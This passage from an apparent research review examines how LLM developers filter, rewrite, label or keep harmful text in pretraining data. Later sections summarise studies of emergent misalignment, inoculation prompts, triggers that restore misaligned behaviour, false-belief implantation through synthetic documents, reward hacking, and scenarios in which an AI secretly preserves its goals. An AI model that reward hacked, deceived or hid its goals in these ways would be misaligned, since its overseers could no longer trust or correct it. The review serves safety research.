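Some of the prompt's labels also look inconsistent. Two passages each present an alarming health claim as the finding of a researcher or study, but only one was labeled toxic. That passage claims that a vaccine releases massive doses of spike protein in the brain. The other, which was labeled topical, reports that microwaves change DNA in ways that can lead to cancer.

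People might not answer these questions consistently either. In the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, annotators wanted to keep many sentences because of the political viewpoint they expressed, but cited "politically slanted framing" as a reason to remove 17 sentences. One sentence accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreign voters. All three guardrail models flagged it, but none of the four pretraining filters did. An annotator worried that removing it would mean "loss of some political points of view".

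*Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could misuse alignment methods, warns that data filtering makes it possible to suppress targeted information. It cites a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile keywords to do so. A filter that judges stance could serve a censor better than keywords, because it could remove articles that support a protest and keep those that condemn it. Outsiders can at least check the Microsoft system for such bias, because its makers released the prompt and the expert-labelled pages.

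### Labels for whole documents in 57 languages

HarmFormer works only in English. The closest successor from 2026, *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026), covers 57 languages and reads documents of up to about 64,000 tokens. It consists of three small language models trained to describe a document by 18 properties, including subject, quality, type and safety. The instructions for the safety label include the rule "Intent matters" and distinguish discussing a harmful topic for education from promoting it.

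The safety label has five levels: safe, mild concerns, not safe for work, harmful and illegal. Historical discussion of a sensitive topic can fall under mild concerns, while hate speech and the glorification of violence count as harmful. However, the not-safe-for-work level includes graphic descriptions of violence and medical matters. A survivor's detailed account of a massacre could therefore get the same label as pornography, and a developer who removed everything at that level would also remove the account.

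The other properties could help correct this. One of them assigns each document one of 18 types, including news report, legal document, analysis and opinion piece. A developer could remove documents marked harmful unless they are also labelled as legal documents or news reports, much like a purpose exception in a statute. The exception would be only as reliable as the document-type label, and a propaganda outlet can write in the style of a news report.

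Idahl and colleagues have released labels for more than three billion documents. One Nvidia H100 chip running their largest model can label a million documents in about ten hours. At that rate, labelling all the deduplicated web pages that Reflection collected for Beam would take about a million chip-hours. A developer would probably run filters that need less compute first and label only the remaining pages.

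How well the models judge intent is still unclear. The researchers tested them by comparing their labels for 3,000 documents with Gemini 3 Pro's labels rather than with human ones. The largest model scored 0.779 for agreement across 17 properties, but that score mostly reflects properties unrelated to harm. The training labels also came from large commercial models. Some of these refused to label problematic documents, so they provided no examples of how to tell quotation from endorsement in those documents, and people labelled a small number by hand.

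*Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains safety classifiers to summarise what a chatbot user is trying to do before judging whether the request is harmful. The same approach might help with web pages, but a filter would have to work out what a page's author wants readers to believe or do, rather than what a user is asking a chatbot for.

### Removing a passage and keeping the page

A filter could also delete the quoted abuse and keep the rest of the page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this method on a different problem, removing medical knowledge from a model while keeping related knowledge such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities.

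Researchers labelled individual tokens as medical or not, then compared two ways of filtering the medical ones with discarding whole documents. In the first, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to the model's ability in biology than discarding documents did. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have, compared with about 30-fold for discarding documents.

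In the appeal judgment in Lucy Connolly's case, a token filter could skip her post and keep the judges' reasoning about it. The first method seems better suited to this, because the model would still read the post while learning to predict what the judges wrote. With a placeholder, it would read an explanation of why some unknown words were criminal. A drawback of the first method, as Rathi and Radford point out, is that a model may still learn something about the filtered tokens from reading them.

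Nobody has shown that token filtering works for hateful quotations. The medical filter detects a subject, whether or not the author approves of it. So does the filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which removes text that could help someone make biological weapons. The author's stance matters little for practical instructions. But to remove a racist post and keep a full quotation of it, a token filter would need to detect the author's stance, just as a page filter does.

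Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier can still suppress a subject if the developer lowers its threshold and trains the model with enough compute. That is useful when recall is the priority, but with harmful speech a lower threshold would remove more discussion of harm.

### What developers report using

Five developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe their training data without mentioning a harm filter that separates discussion from promotion. They may leave out some methods, and none of the reports comes from the companies with the strongest models.

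*Apertus* (2025) describes the most elaborate toxicity filter of the five, with a separate classifier for each of nine languages. Each classifier was trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples and has no category for text that discusses harm. The developers removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language, regardless of how much harmful text that language contained. Mendu and colleagues estimated that 3.9% of FineWeb's pages were toxic across all five harms. By that estimate, even a perfect ranking would have removed some harmless English pages, although the two projects define toxicity differently.

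*From Data to Device*, which describes a small German-language model, still uses Shutterstock's list, in German and English, but removes a text only if the proportion of profane words exceeds a limit. For long documents, this is an easy improvement on C4's rule. A court judgment that quotes one insult in 5,000 words would probably survive, while a two-line news item containing the same insult might not. The paper also blocks web addresses in categories that include "fake news".

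*EngGPT2* (2026) describes relying on cleaning that its dataset suppliers had already done, such as removing duplicates, identifying languages and stripping out boilerplate. A developer who does this inherits the suppliers' decisions about harm. *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves the detection of individual harms to future work.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model trained on about 27 trillion tokens. For part of its German text, the developers kept the tenth of web pages with the highest educational scores from propella-1. Their account of the data does not mention using propella-1's safety label, even though Droste and Idahl worked on both propella-1 and Soofi S.

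Selecting for educational value can itself remove discussion of harm. Under the propella-1 instructions, opinion pieces have little or no educational value unless they include practical guidance, and Idahl and colleagues warn that legal analysis may score poorly on such scales. A newspaper column condemning a racist speech could fail this test even if no harm filter was applied. Soofi S adds a licensed archive of 193 million articles from German newspapers and trade magazines, which makes up for some of the loss. Choosing a source this way preserves a lot of reporting without requiring a model to judge each article's stance, but it doesn't preserve testimony published elsewhere.

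Developers also lack evidence that a three-way filter would produce a better model. Mendu and colleagues left it to future work to train a model on their filtered data, and Idahl and colleagues had not tested whether their labels improve training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) goes further by scoring pages for harm and training on rewritten versions of the harmful ones.

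## Rewriting, labelling or keeping harmful text

A filter keeps or discards each page, so if it misclassifies the author's stance, it either removes a discussion of harm or lets harmful speech in. Researchers have tried to avoid that choice by rewriting harmful text, labelling it, or keeping it and correcting the model later. *Safety Pretraining* combines rewriting with labels. Its researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text, and used a safety score to decide what to do with each web page.

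### A score that follows the subject

The score runs from 0 to 5, and a page gets the highest score for which it meets any criterion.

| Score | Examples from the rubric | Treatment |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | No violence, adult themes or references to illegal activities | Kept |
| 1 | Mild swearing, references to alcohol | Rewritten |
| 2 | Mild medical advice without a disclaimer, brief mentions of political or religious beliefs | Rewritten |
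| 3 | Brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crimes; insults to social groups | Rewritten |
| 4 | Slurs aimed at people, extremist beliefs, detailed references to illegal activities | Turned into refusals |
| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, promotion of illegal acts | Turned into refusals |

Under these criteria, a two-line report of a burglary scores 3, the same as a page that insults a social group. A detailed account of a fraud trial could score 4, the same as a page that encourages self-harm. Raters are told to consider context and tone, so a careful rater might make allowances, but no criterion lowers a page's score for reporting, teaching about or condemning a harm. The rubric's stated aim is to judge whether text suits the public, schools and general audiences. The researchers used this test of harm to readers to decide what a model should learn from.

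The scoring also errs towards caution, because two programs score each page and the higher score counts. This catches more unsafe text but also flags more safe text. Some of the scorers that the researchers rejected were much worse, including one that gave a page of Christmas worksheets for small children a 3 for "illegal activity".

### Lessons for middle-school pupils

Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 as text for middle-school pupils. Its instructions varied the format at random, so a page might become a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and a child. The model had to keep the core ideas, explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. The resulting corpus contained about 100 billion tokens.

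The researchers turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. They then had a model convert these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which they call moral education.

To test the effect, they trained each model as an assistant in the same way, including safety training, and then trained it further on harmless school mathematics. Extra training of this kind often weakens the effects of safety training. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with.

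| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scoring 0 and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model more compliant with harmful requests than not filtering at all. The researchers attribute this to the model never seeing unsafe text and so not learning how to respond to it. Before the mathematics training, the assistants they compared complied with almost no harmful requests, so their table mostly shows how well safety training survived later changes.

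The researchers credit moral education with the largest gain, but by their own figures it was the smallest of the three additions, at 5.1 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for refusals and 10.2 for rewritten pages. Because they added the three in a fixed order, the figures don't show how much each would contribute alone. The refusals also train the model in exactly the behaviour that improves its test score. A lower score is good evidence that a model refuses more reliably, but little evidence of whether it retains the information in the original pages.

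### The Duluth postcard

One of the paper's examples shows what rewriting can lose. The original text is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It states that two of the Black victims are still hanging in the picture while the third is on the ground, and that lynching postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States. The rest is website clutter. The page was already a discussion of harm, because nothing on it approves of the killings.

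In the rewritten version, a child asks about an old postcard that showed "some people hanging from trees". The parent explains that these were lynchings, a painful part of the country's history, and often connected to racism. The paper prints only the opening of the conversation, which does not mention Duluth, 1920, the trade in souvenirs, the number of victims or the fact that they were Black. Some of these facts may appear later. The rewritten version also wrongly adds the trees. The original does not mention them, and the mob in Duluth hanged Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie from a lamp post.

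The researchers' early instructions produced text that often skipped critical details, so they repeatedly revised the wording to prevent this. But some of the loss comes from the format. A rule that every sentence must be safe in isolation makes it hard to quote a threat exactly, and a court or historian may need the exact words. Rewriting a survivor's testimony as a parent's explanation also means the model sees a summary of what happened to somebody instead of the witness's own account.

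The benchmarks in *Safety Pretraining* don't measure any of this. They cover school science, common sense, arithmetic and general knowledge. The average score rose slightly with rewritten text, from 42.8% to 43.5%, but the score on TriviaQA, a quiz of general facts, fell from 35.2% to 33.0%. That drop would fit a loss of factual detail, although it is small.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study that shares several authors, provides contrary evidence. A model whose training included rewritten text and refusals from the start answered 12.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly, against 6.0% for a model trained only on safe pages. Rewriting may therefore preserve facts that removal would lose, even if it preserves fewer than the original text would. A more direct test would list the names, dates, places and quotations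 in a sample of pages and count how many remain after rewriting.

### Politer wording for the same claim

A rewriter can also change only the abusive words. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, did this in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on hate speech, so that it would predict hateful words.
2. While a larger model rewrote each text, their program lowered the scores of words that the hateful model favoured much more than the larger model did.
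3. They generated several versions and kept the one with the best average of two scores, one for low toxicity and one for closeness in meaning to the original.

After further training on the rewritten text, GPT-2 XL produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 18% of prompts, compared with 54% without treatment and 42% with the best earlier methods. But the model's writing became less fluent and less varied. Shao and colleagues warn that rewriting can weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity, both of which matter in counterspeech and testimony.

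The rewritten corpus consisted of hateful statements, so staying close to the original meaning is an odd goal. Rewording the claim that a minority is greedy in polite language does not remove the claim. The researchers acknowledge that such methods could help people write harmful statements that look "superficially safe". They also tested the method by further training finished models, so the results do not show what would happen if a developer rewrote a whole pretraining corpus this way.

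### Labels that a model learns to follow

Labelling leaves the wording of the training text unchanged. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before every sentence, depending on its score from a toxicity classifier. In this method, called conditional training, the model learns to predict each sentence from its marker and the preceding text. When someone uses the model, the developer inserts the "good" marker first, and the model generates the kind of sentence that followed that marker in training.

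The models had only 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Conditional training cut the average toxicity of their output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1, with little or no damage to their other abilities. However, the same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output, so it would make the same mistakes in both. Filtering the corpus was competitive with conditional training. When an automated attacker searched for prompts that drew out offensive replies, every model's toxicity score kept rising over ten rounds, although conditional training slowed the rise considerably.

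In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) used larger models and labels in plain English. They divided the corpus into chunks of 2,000 tokens, scored each for toxicity with Perspective, and put a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before most of the chunks with very low scores. Most chunks scoring above 0.5 got the opposite label. With the non-toxic label in the prompt, the probability of toxic output fell by about 61%, compared with 17% for a model trained with harmless chunks in place of the toxic ones. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 69.5% and 19.6%. Without the label in the prompt, the advantage of labelling largely disappeared.

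Their results also suggest that training on less text may partly explain why filtered models recognised abuse less well in earlier studies. When the researchers replaced toxic chunks with other text, the filtered models detected offensive language about as well as the labelled ones. Detection worsened by 8% when they removed toxic documents without replacing them.

How well labelling preserves discussion of harm depends largely on how much text each label covers. Sentence-level labels can mark a quoted insult as bad and the reporter's next sentence as good. A single label covering 2,000 tokens classes the whole news story as toxic because of what it quotes. The story stays in the corpus, but the model learns to avoid writing anything like it whenever the developer asks for non-toxic text.

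Labelling also creates a risk of misuse that removal does not. Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that anyone who can put the toxic label in a prompt can use it to make the model generate toxic text.

### The harmfulness tag

*Safety Pretraining* uses a single warning tag for potentially unsafe content. The researchers inserted the tag at random positions in unsafe text, at a rate of 5% of the text's length, and never in safe text. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives the tag works as a running estimate of whether the text is turning harmful.

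A program called SafeBeam uses that estimate while the model writes. At each step it does the following:

1. It extends several candidate replies by one token each, in several ways.
2. It checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next after each candidate.
3. It discards the half with the highest probability of the tag.
4. From the rest, it keeps the candidates that the model considers most probable as text.

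After mathematics training, the attack success rate was 8.4% with the tag, SafeBeam and all the other measures, compared with 20.0% without the tag. When the researchers introduced the tag only during the later assistant training, the rate was about 30%. Korbak and colleagues had likewise found that labels worked better when used throughout pretraining than when introduced near the end.

SafeBeam ranks candidates against one another and has no fixed standard of harm, so it keeps half of them even if all are harmful. When a user asks for an account of a massacre, it keeps the versions that least resemble text the rubric scored as unsafe, and those may be the vaguest.

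### When to begin

Sam and colleagues tested whether rewritten text, refusals and tags should be included from the start of training. They trained three models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, adding them after 0%, 20% or 60% of training and using only safe pages until then. A fourth model was trained only on safe pages.

With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% usually produced the safest models, and the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was usually best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. But when attackers added automatically optimised strings of text to their requests, a later start made SafeBeam more resistant.

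An early start with SafeBeam also made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests, though a larger share of the answers it did give were helpful. The harmless requests were everyday ones, so they don't show how often the models would refuse a student asking about lynching. The four models were also trained on different amounts of rewritten text, so it is hard to separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Sam and colleagues reply that more rewritten text did not consistently make a model safer.

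### Reading abuse without learning to write it

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) object to labels because a model trained with them still learns to produce the harmful text and only later avoids doing so. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, they propose leaving toxic sentences in the text without training the model to predict them. Rathi and Radford used a similar method to suppress medical knowledge.

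In ordinary training, each token adds a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token, so the model learns to raise *p*. For toxic tokens, Wang and colleagues tried setting the penalty to zero and, separately, replacing it with −log(1 − *p*), which pushes *p* down. In both cases, the model still uses the toxic tokens as context for predicting the harmless ones that follow.

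The researchers took OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, shortly before the end of its training and added 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Both versions recognised toxic comments better than a model trained normally on the same documents, and they produced significantly less toxic text. Training on only the harmless sentences from those documents did not improve recognition, so the improvement apparently depended on including the abusive text.

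Like Rathi and Radford's method, this could suit court judgments and news stories that quote a threat before condemning it. But the experiment used Reddit threads, where one insult may well lead to another, and nobody has repeated it with journalism or court records.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* for keeping toxic text and training on it normally. They suggest that a model trained on very little abuse represents toxicity in much the same way as unrelated ideas, so a developer who suppresses toxicity also damages the model's representation of those ideas.

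The researchers describe each concept as a direction in the model's internal numbers, and measure its entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's. A value of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as one of them. In a tiny artificial model, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

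They then trained Olmo-1B models from scratch on C4, with posts from the forum 4chan making up between 0% and 25% of the text. They kept the amount of C4 the same, so the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens. As the share of 4chan text rose, the models became steadily better at identifying toxic statements, in line with what Longpre and colleagues had found.

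The researchers used steering to reduce toxic output. Steering shifts the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The table compares two of the models. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher prediction loss means the model predicts ordinary text less well.

| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
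| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the other model, as expected. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the other model with medium steering and also predicted ordinary text better, so stronger steering alone does not explain the improvement. Strong steering, however, considerably damaged its language.

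The benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text and shrank above that. With one common method of training on people's preferences, toxicity fell from 38.9 to 27.5, but with ordinary training on example answers it fell only from 39.3 to 37.6. Under strong steering, fewer automated attacks also succeeded against the 4chan model (38.5% compared with 46%), although with 200 test prompts that difference could be due to chance.

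The experiment used only about a thousandth as much training text as Soofi S, the German and English model described earlier. A larger corpus may contain enough abuse for a model to represent toxicity well without any additions, even if toxic pages are a tiny share of it.

4chan is also a poor stand-in for the harmful text that a filter removes. Li and colleagues treat C4 as almost entirely clean and 4chan as almost entirely toxic, but Mendu and colleagues estimate that C4 contains some toxic pages and even more that discuss harm. The 4chan posts came from a single forum section, "Politically Incorrect", whose slang and style could make toxicity unusually easy for a model to separate from everything else. A polished racist essay would be a harder test. Li and colleagues also call 25% exaggerated and do not recommend it.

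Keeping everything prevents over-removal, since no news report or testimony leaves the corpus, but it makes the base model more toxic. This matters most when a developer publishes the model for others to run, because those users can leave out the steering. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities discussed by more than 100 conference participants, concludes that harmful pretraining data sometimes improves a system's safety and sometimes worsens it.

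### Annotated editions and warning screens

Publishers faced a similar choice over Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. The state of Bavaria used its copyright to block reprints in Germany until the copyright expired at the end of 2015. In January 2016 the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich published a critical edition of almost 2,000 pages. It reproduces the whole text and surrounds it with more than 3,500 notes that correct false claims, trace Hitler's sources and describe what later happened. Charlotte Knobloch, a Holocaust survivor who led Munich's Jewish community, opposed republishing the book even with notes.

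Rewriting harmful text is like publishing the critical edition's notes without the book, simplified for twelve-year-olds. Readers of the critical edition can check each note against the passage it criticises, but a model trained on the Duluth conversation has no source text to compare it with, so it cannot detect that the trees were invented. The quality also differs, since historians spent years annotating one book, while a small language model rewrote 100 billion tokens.

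A harmfulness tag resembles the warning screens that platforms put over graphic pictures. Both leave the material intact and come with little or no explanation of what is wrong with it. Viewers can decide not to look behind a warning screen, but a model in training still processes the text after a tag. The tag is therefore useful mainly because a program like SafeBeam can avoid it later. Keeping 4chan posts without labels relies on good later training to teach the model what is wrong with them.

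None of these experiments tested the equivalent of the critical edition, which keeps the original words and puts a specific, accurate explanation beside them. If such explanations affect what a model learns, annotation would preserve the evidence that rewriting loses and give the reasons that a tag leaves out. It would not fully answer Knobloch's objection, because a model trained on the annotated book could still learn to recite Hitler's text without the notes. Wang and colleagues' method might reduce that risk, because the model would read the criticised passages but be trained to predict only the notes.

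## What models learn from harmful text that is framed as harmful

Courts and platforms assume that a quotation affects people differently when the surrounding text reports or condemns it. A model learns to predict the quoted words either way, but the surrounding text could still affect what it learns. For example, a model trained on the appeal judgment in Lucy Connolly's case learns to predict her post after text in which the judges introduce it as the offence. Several experiments bear on whether a model applies what it learns this way only after such an introduction or also without one.

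### Insecure code marked "do not use"

The least encouraging result comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on a mix of clean code and code with security flaws, and varied how the flawed code was framed. The table shows how often each version of the model wrote insecure code when asked for an ordinary program.

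| Training examples | Insecure code in the output |
|---|---:|
| None (the model as it was) | 16.7% |
| Insecure code without comment | 83.3% |
| Insecure code marked "DO NOT USE" or similar | 76.7% |
| Prose descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings made little difference to how often the model wrote flawed code. However, all the output from the model trained on warnings contained the warning format, so it had learned to write the warning and the code together. Flawed code with a notice not to use it is less dangerous than flawed code without one, but both count the same in the table.

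The percentages are all consistent with samples of just 30 outputs. If the samples were that small, the difference between plain and labelled code is two outputs, and the apparent effect of prose descriptions could be chance. The study also has a single author, tests only small models and covers only code. A request for a database query calls for code, but few ordinary requests call for a hateful post, so a model has fewer occasions to repeat one.

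### False claims under a disclaimer

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in a much larger model. They used a language model to write news articles, textbooks and other documents that presented a false claim as true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Afterwards the model usually answered as if the claim were true, even when a second model argued against it.

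In a further test, the researchers put a disclaimer at the top of every document. One version said that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and a longer version also identified the false parts. Both weakened the effect for absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but made little or no difference for plausible ones, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. When the researchers asked models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised them as false. The models could therefore understand the disclaimer but apparently made little use of it while learning.

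The longer disclaimer is a poor equivalent of the notes in the critical edition of *Mein Kampf*, because an uninterrupted false account followed it.

Framing did work when Slocum and colleagues turned the claims into conversations and added a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's first message. The prompt told the model that the claims were false but that it had to pretend they were true. Without the prompt, the model no longer treated the claims as true. The same approach worked less well in documents. The researchers suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role it was playing.

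### Bad code written on request

Other experiments measure how far bad behaviour spreads beyond the training examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Betley and others published in 2025, in which they fine-tuned models to give users insecure code that the users had not asked for. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Such broad bad behaviour after training on one narrow kind of bad example is called emergent misalignment.

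Betley's team also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. These models did not become broadly misaligned. Because the answers were identical, the difference must have come from the requests. The team's explanation was that a well-meaning assistant might write flawed code for a teacher, so a model can learn to write it without learning malice.

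In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method. They add a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait during training, then remove it when they use the model. Training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misalignment. The same prompt worked when the training examples showed a model cheating at tasks, and even when they expressed unpopular tastes in art and music.

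Tan and colleagues think the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. The prompt's meaning mattered, since one that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked but a similarly worded one without them did not. The researchers also regard requests for teaching examples as a kind of inoculation.

These findings do not contradict Enkhbayar's, because inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, and Enkhbayar measured only the code, not whether the model became malicious in other ways. The framing also differs, since inoculation prompts and teachers' requests call for the bad code, whereas warning labels condemn it. None of these experiments shows that condemnation prevents emergent misalignment.

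### Cues that bring the behaviour back

When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the teaching experiment with GPT-4.1, the model again gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When they put the same questions inside a message about preparing class materials "for legitimate purposes only", similar to the training requests, the rate rose to an average of 7.1%. In one answer about gender roles, the model said that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. For GPT-4o, the other model tested, the rate with the classroom wording was only 0.3%.

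Inoculation prompts can leave similar triggers. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. A model trained without the prompt called itself Hitler 31% of the time when given a formatting instruction from the training examples. Inoculation nearly eliminated this in most training runs. But when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the rate approached 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often made the model call itself Hitler. A different inoculation prompt left fewer triggers, so the results depend heavily on wording.

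GPT-4o trained on one part insecure code to four parts harmless conversation gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for text formatted like code. Harmful speech in a web corpus is also mixed with harmless text, so a test that uses only ordinary questions could miss what a model has learned from it.

### Explaining the frame in advance

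A developer could try to teach a model how to interpret bad examples before training the model on them. One time to do this is during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and assistant training that uses a smaller, selected body of text.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a new token to stand for a quarantine and wrote documents about AI systems that misbehave only inside it. In one document, a user describes jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI recommends rest and ibuprofen. In a note that follows, a researcher explains that the AI deliberately played down a possible heart attack and would normally send the user to emergency services. The document is much closer to a critical edition than to a page with a disclaimer at the top, because it includes both the harmful advice and an exact explanation of what is wrong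 with it.

The team midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of such documents, mixed with ordinary text. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the quarantine token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. The table compares it with a model without inoculation.

| Model and test prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
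|---|---:|---:|
| No inoculation | 49% | 41% |
| Inoculation midtraining, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Inoculation midtraining, prompt mentioning "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The last row uses the ordinary word "quarantine" instead of the special token, yet most of the misbehaviour returned. An inoculation prompt, which needs no midtraining, reduced risky advice further and did about as well on broader misalignment.

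The method had no consistent effect on a 30-billion-parameter model. In a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced broader misalignment but did not notably reduce risky advice. The team had tuned the settings only for the 120-billion-parameter model, so better settings might help the other two. The explanations may not account for the whole benefit, because documents about harmless special modes, including one in which the AI relates everything to baking, also reduced misalignment in the 120-billion-parameter model, though by less.

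Adding more inoculation documents did not always help. In a separate series of tests, the rate of risky advice rose from 26% with 300 million tokens of these documents to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models struggle to learn negations and conditions from documents, so many examples of bad behaviour may outweigh the statement that it belongs only in quarantine. They did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, adding commentary to harmful text may not reliably make it safe.

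Jose and Stastny (2026) had less success with reward hacking in *Shallow Beliefs*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on coding problems where the model could succeed by cheating.

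Training on the documents led the model to describe reward hacking favourably and defend that view in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment across training runs, while the other models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. An inoculation prompt with much the same message, however, prevented the broader misalignment.

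Documents could create a new association. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences gave more consequentialist answers after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents do not easily override associations that a model already has. They tested one model and a fairly small amount of text, and their documents excused bad behaviour rather than condemning it. Still, their result is a reason not to judge a framing method only by the opinions the model states.

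### Stories about misbehaving AI

*Alignment Pretraining* provides rare evidence from pretraining. The researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, then had each act as an AI assistant and choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. One action was always misaligned, such as designing a successor that would secretly preserve the model's own goals. For two of the models, synthetic stories made up about 1% of the training text. They based the stories on some of the test scenarios and held back others to see whether any effect spread to them.

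| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching stories | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Descriptions of AI behaviour therefore influenced the model's choices even though they were not instructions. Adding good stories worked much better than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding the stories alone. The good stories often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, so a filter that removed every mention of misaligned behaviour would have discarded some of the most useful text in the experiment.

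The study does not show whether warnings about AI made the unfiltered model worse. Its filter did not separate warnings from favourable stories, and the researchers did not compare approving and disapproving accounts of the same behaviour. Stories about AI are also a special case because they describe the role the model will later play. A newspaper report of a racist post describes what a person did, so a model might not apply it to itself in the same way.

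Some of the benefit survived assistant training. When the system prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI now also made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that training on more bad behaviour early on may make it easier to correct later, as Li and colleagues found with 4chan posts. But the researchers who tested the AI stories trained only one model for each condition, and choosing between two written options is a simple test. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining (2026)* describes mixed evidence on whether such effects last, including an OpenAI study in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear once models learned to reason at length.

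### The same answers as examples and as documents

Framing can have a much stronger effect when a model reads harmful text in a prompt rather than training on it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial or sports advice, then asked it questions mostly on other subjects. In one version, the advice appeared as an assistant's answers to users, which demonstrate how to reply. In the other, the same words appeared as excerpts from documents.

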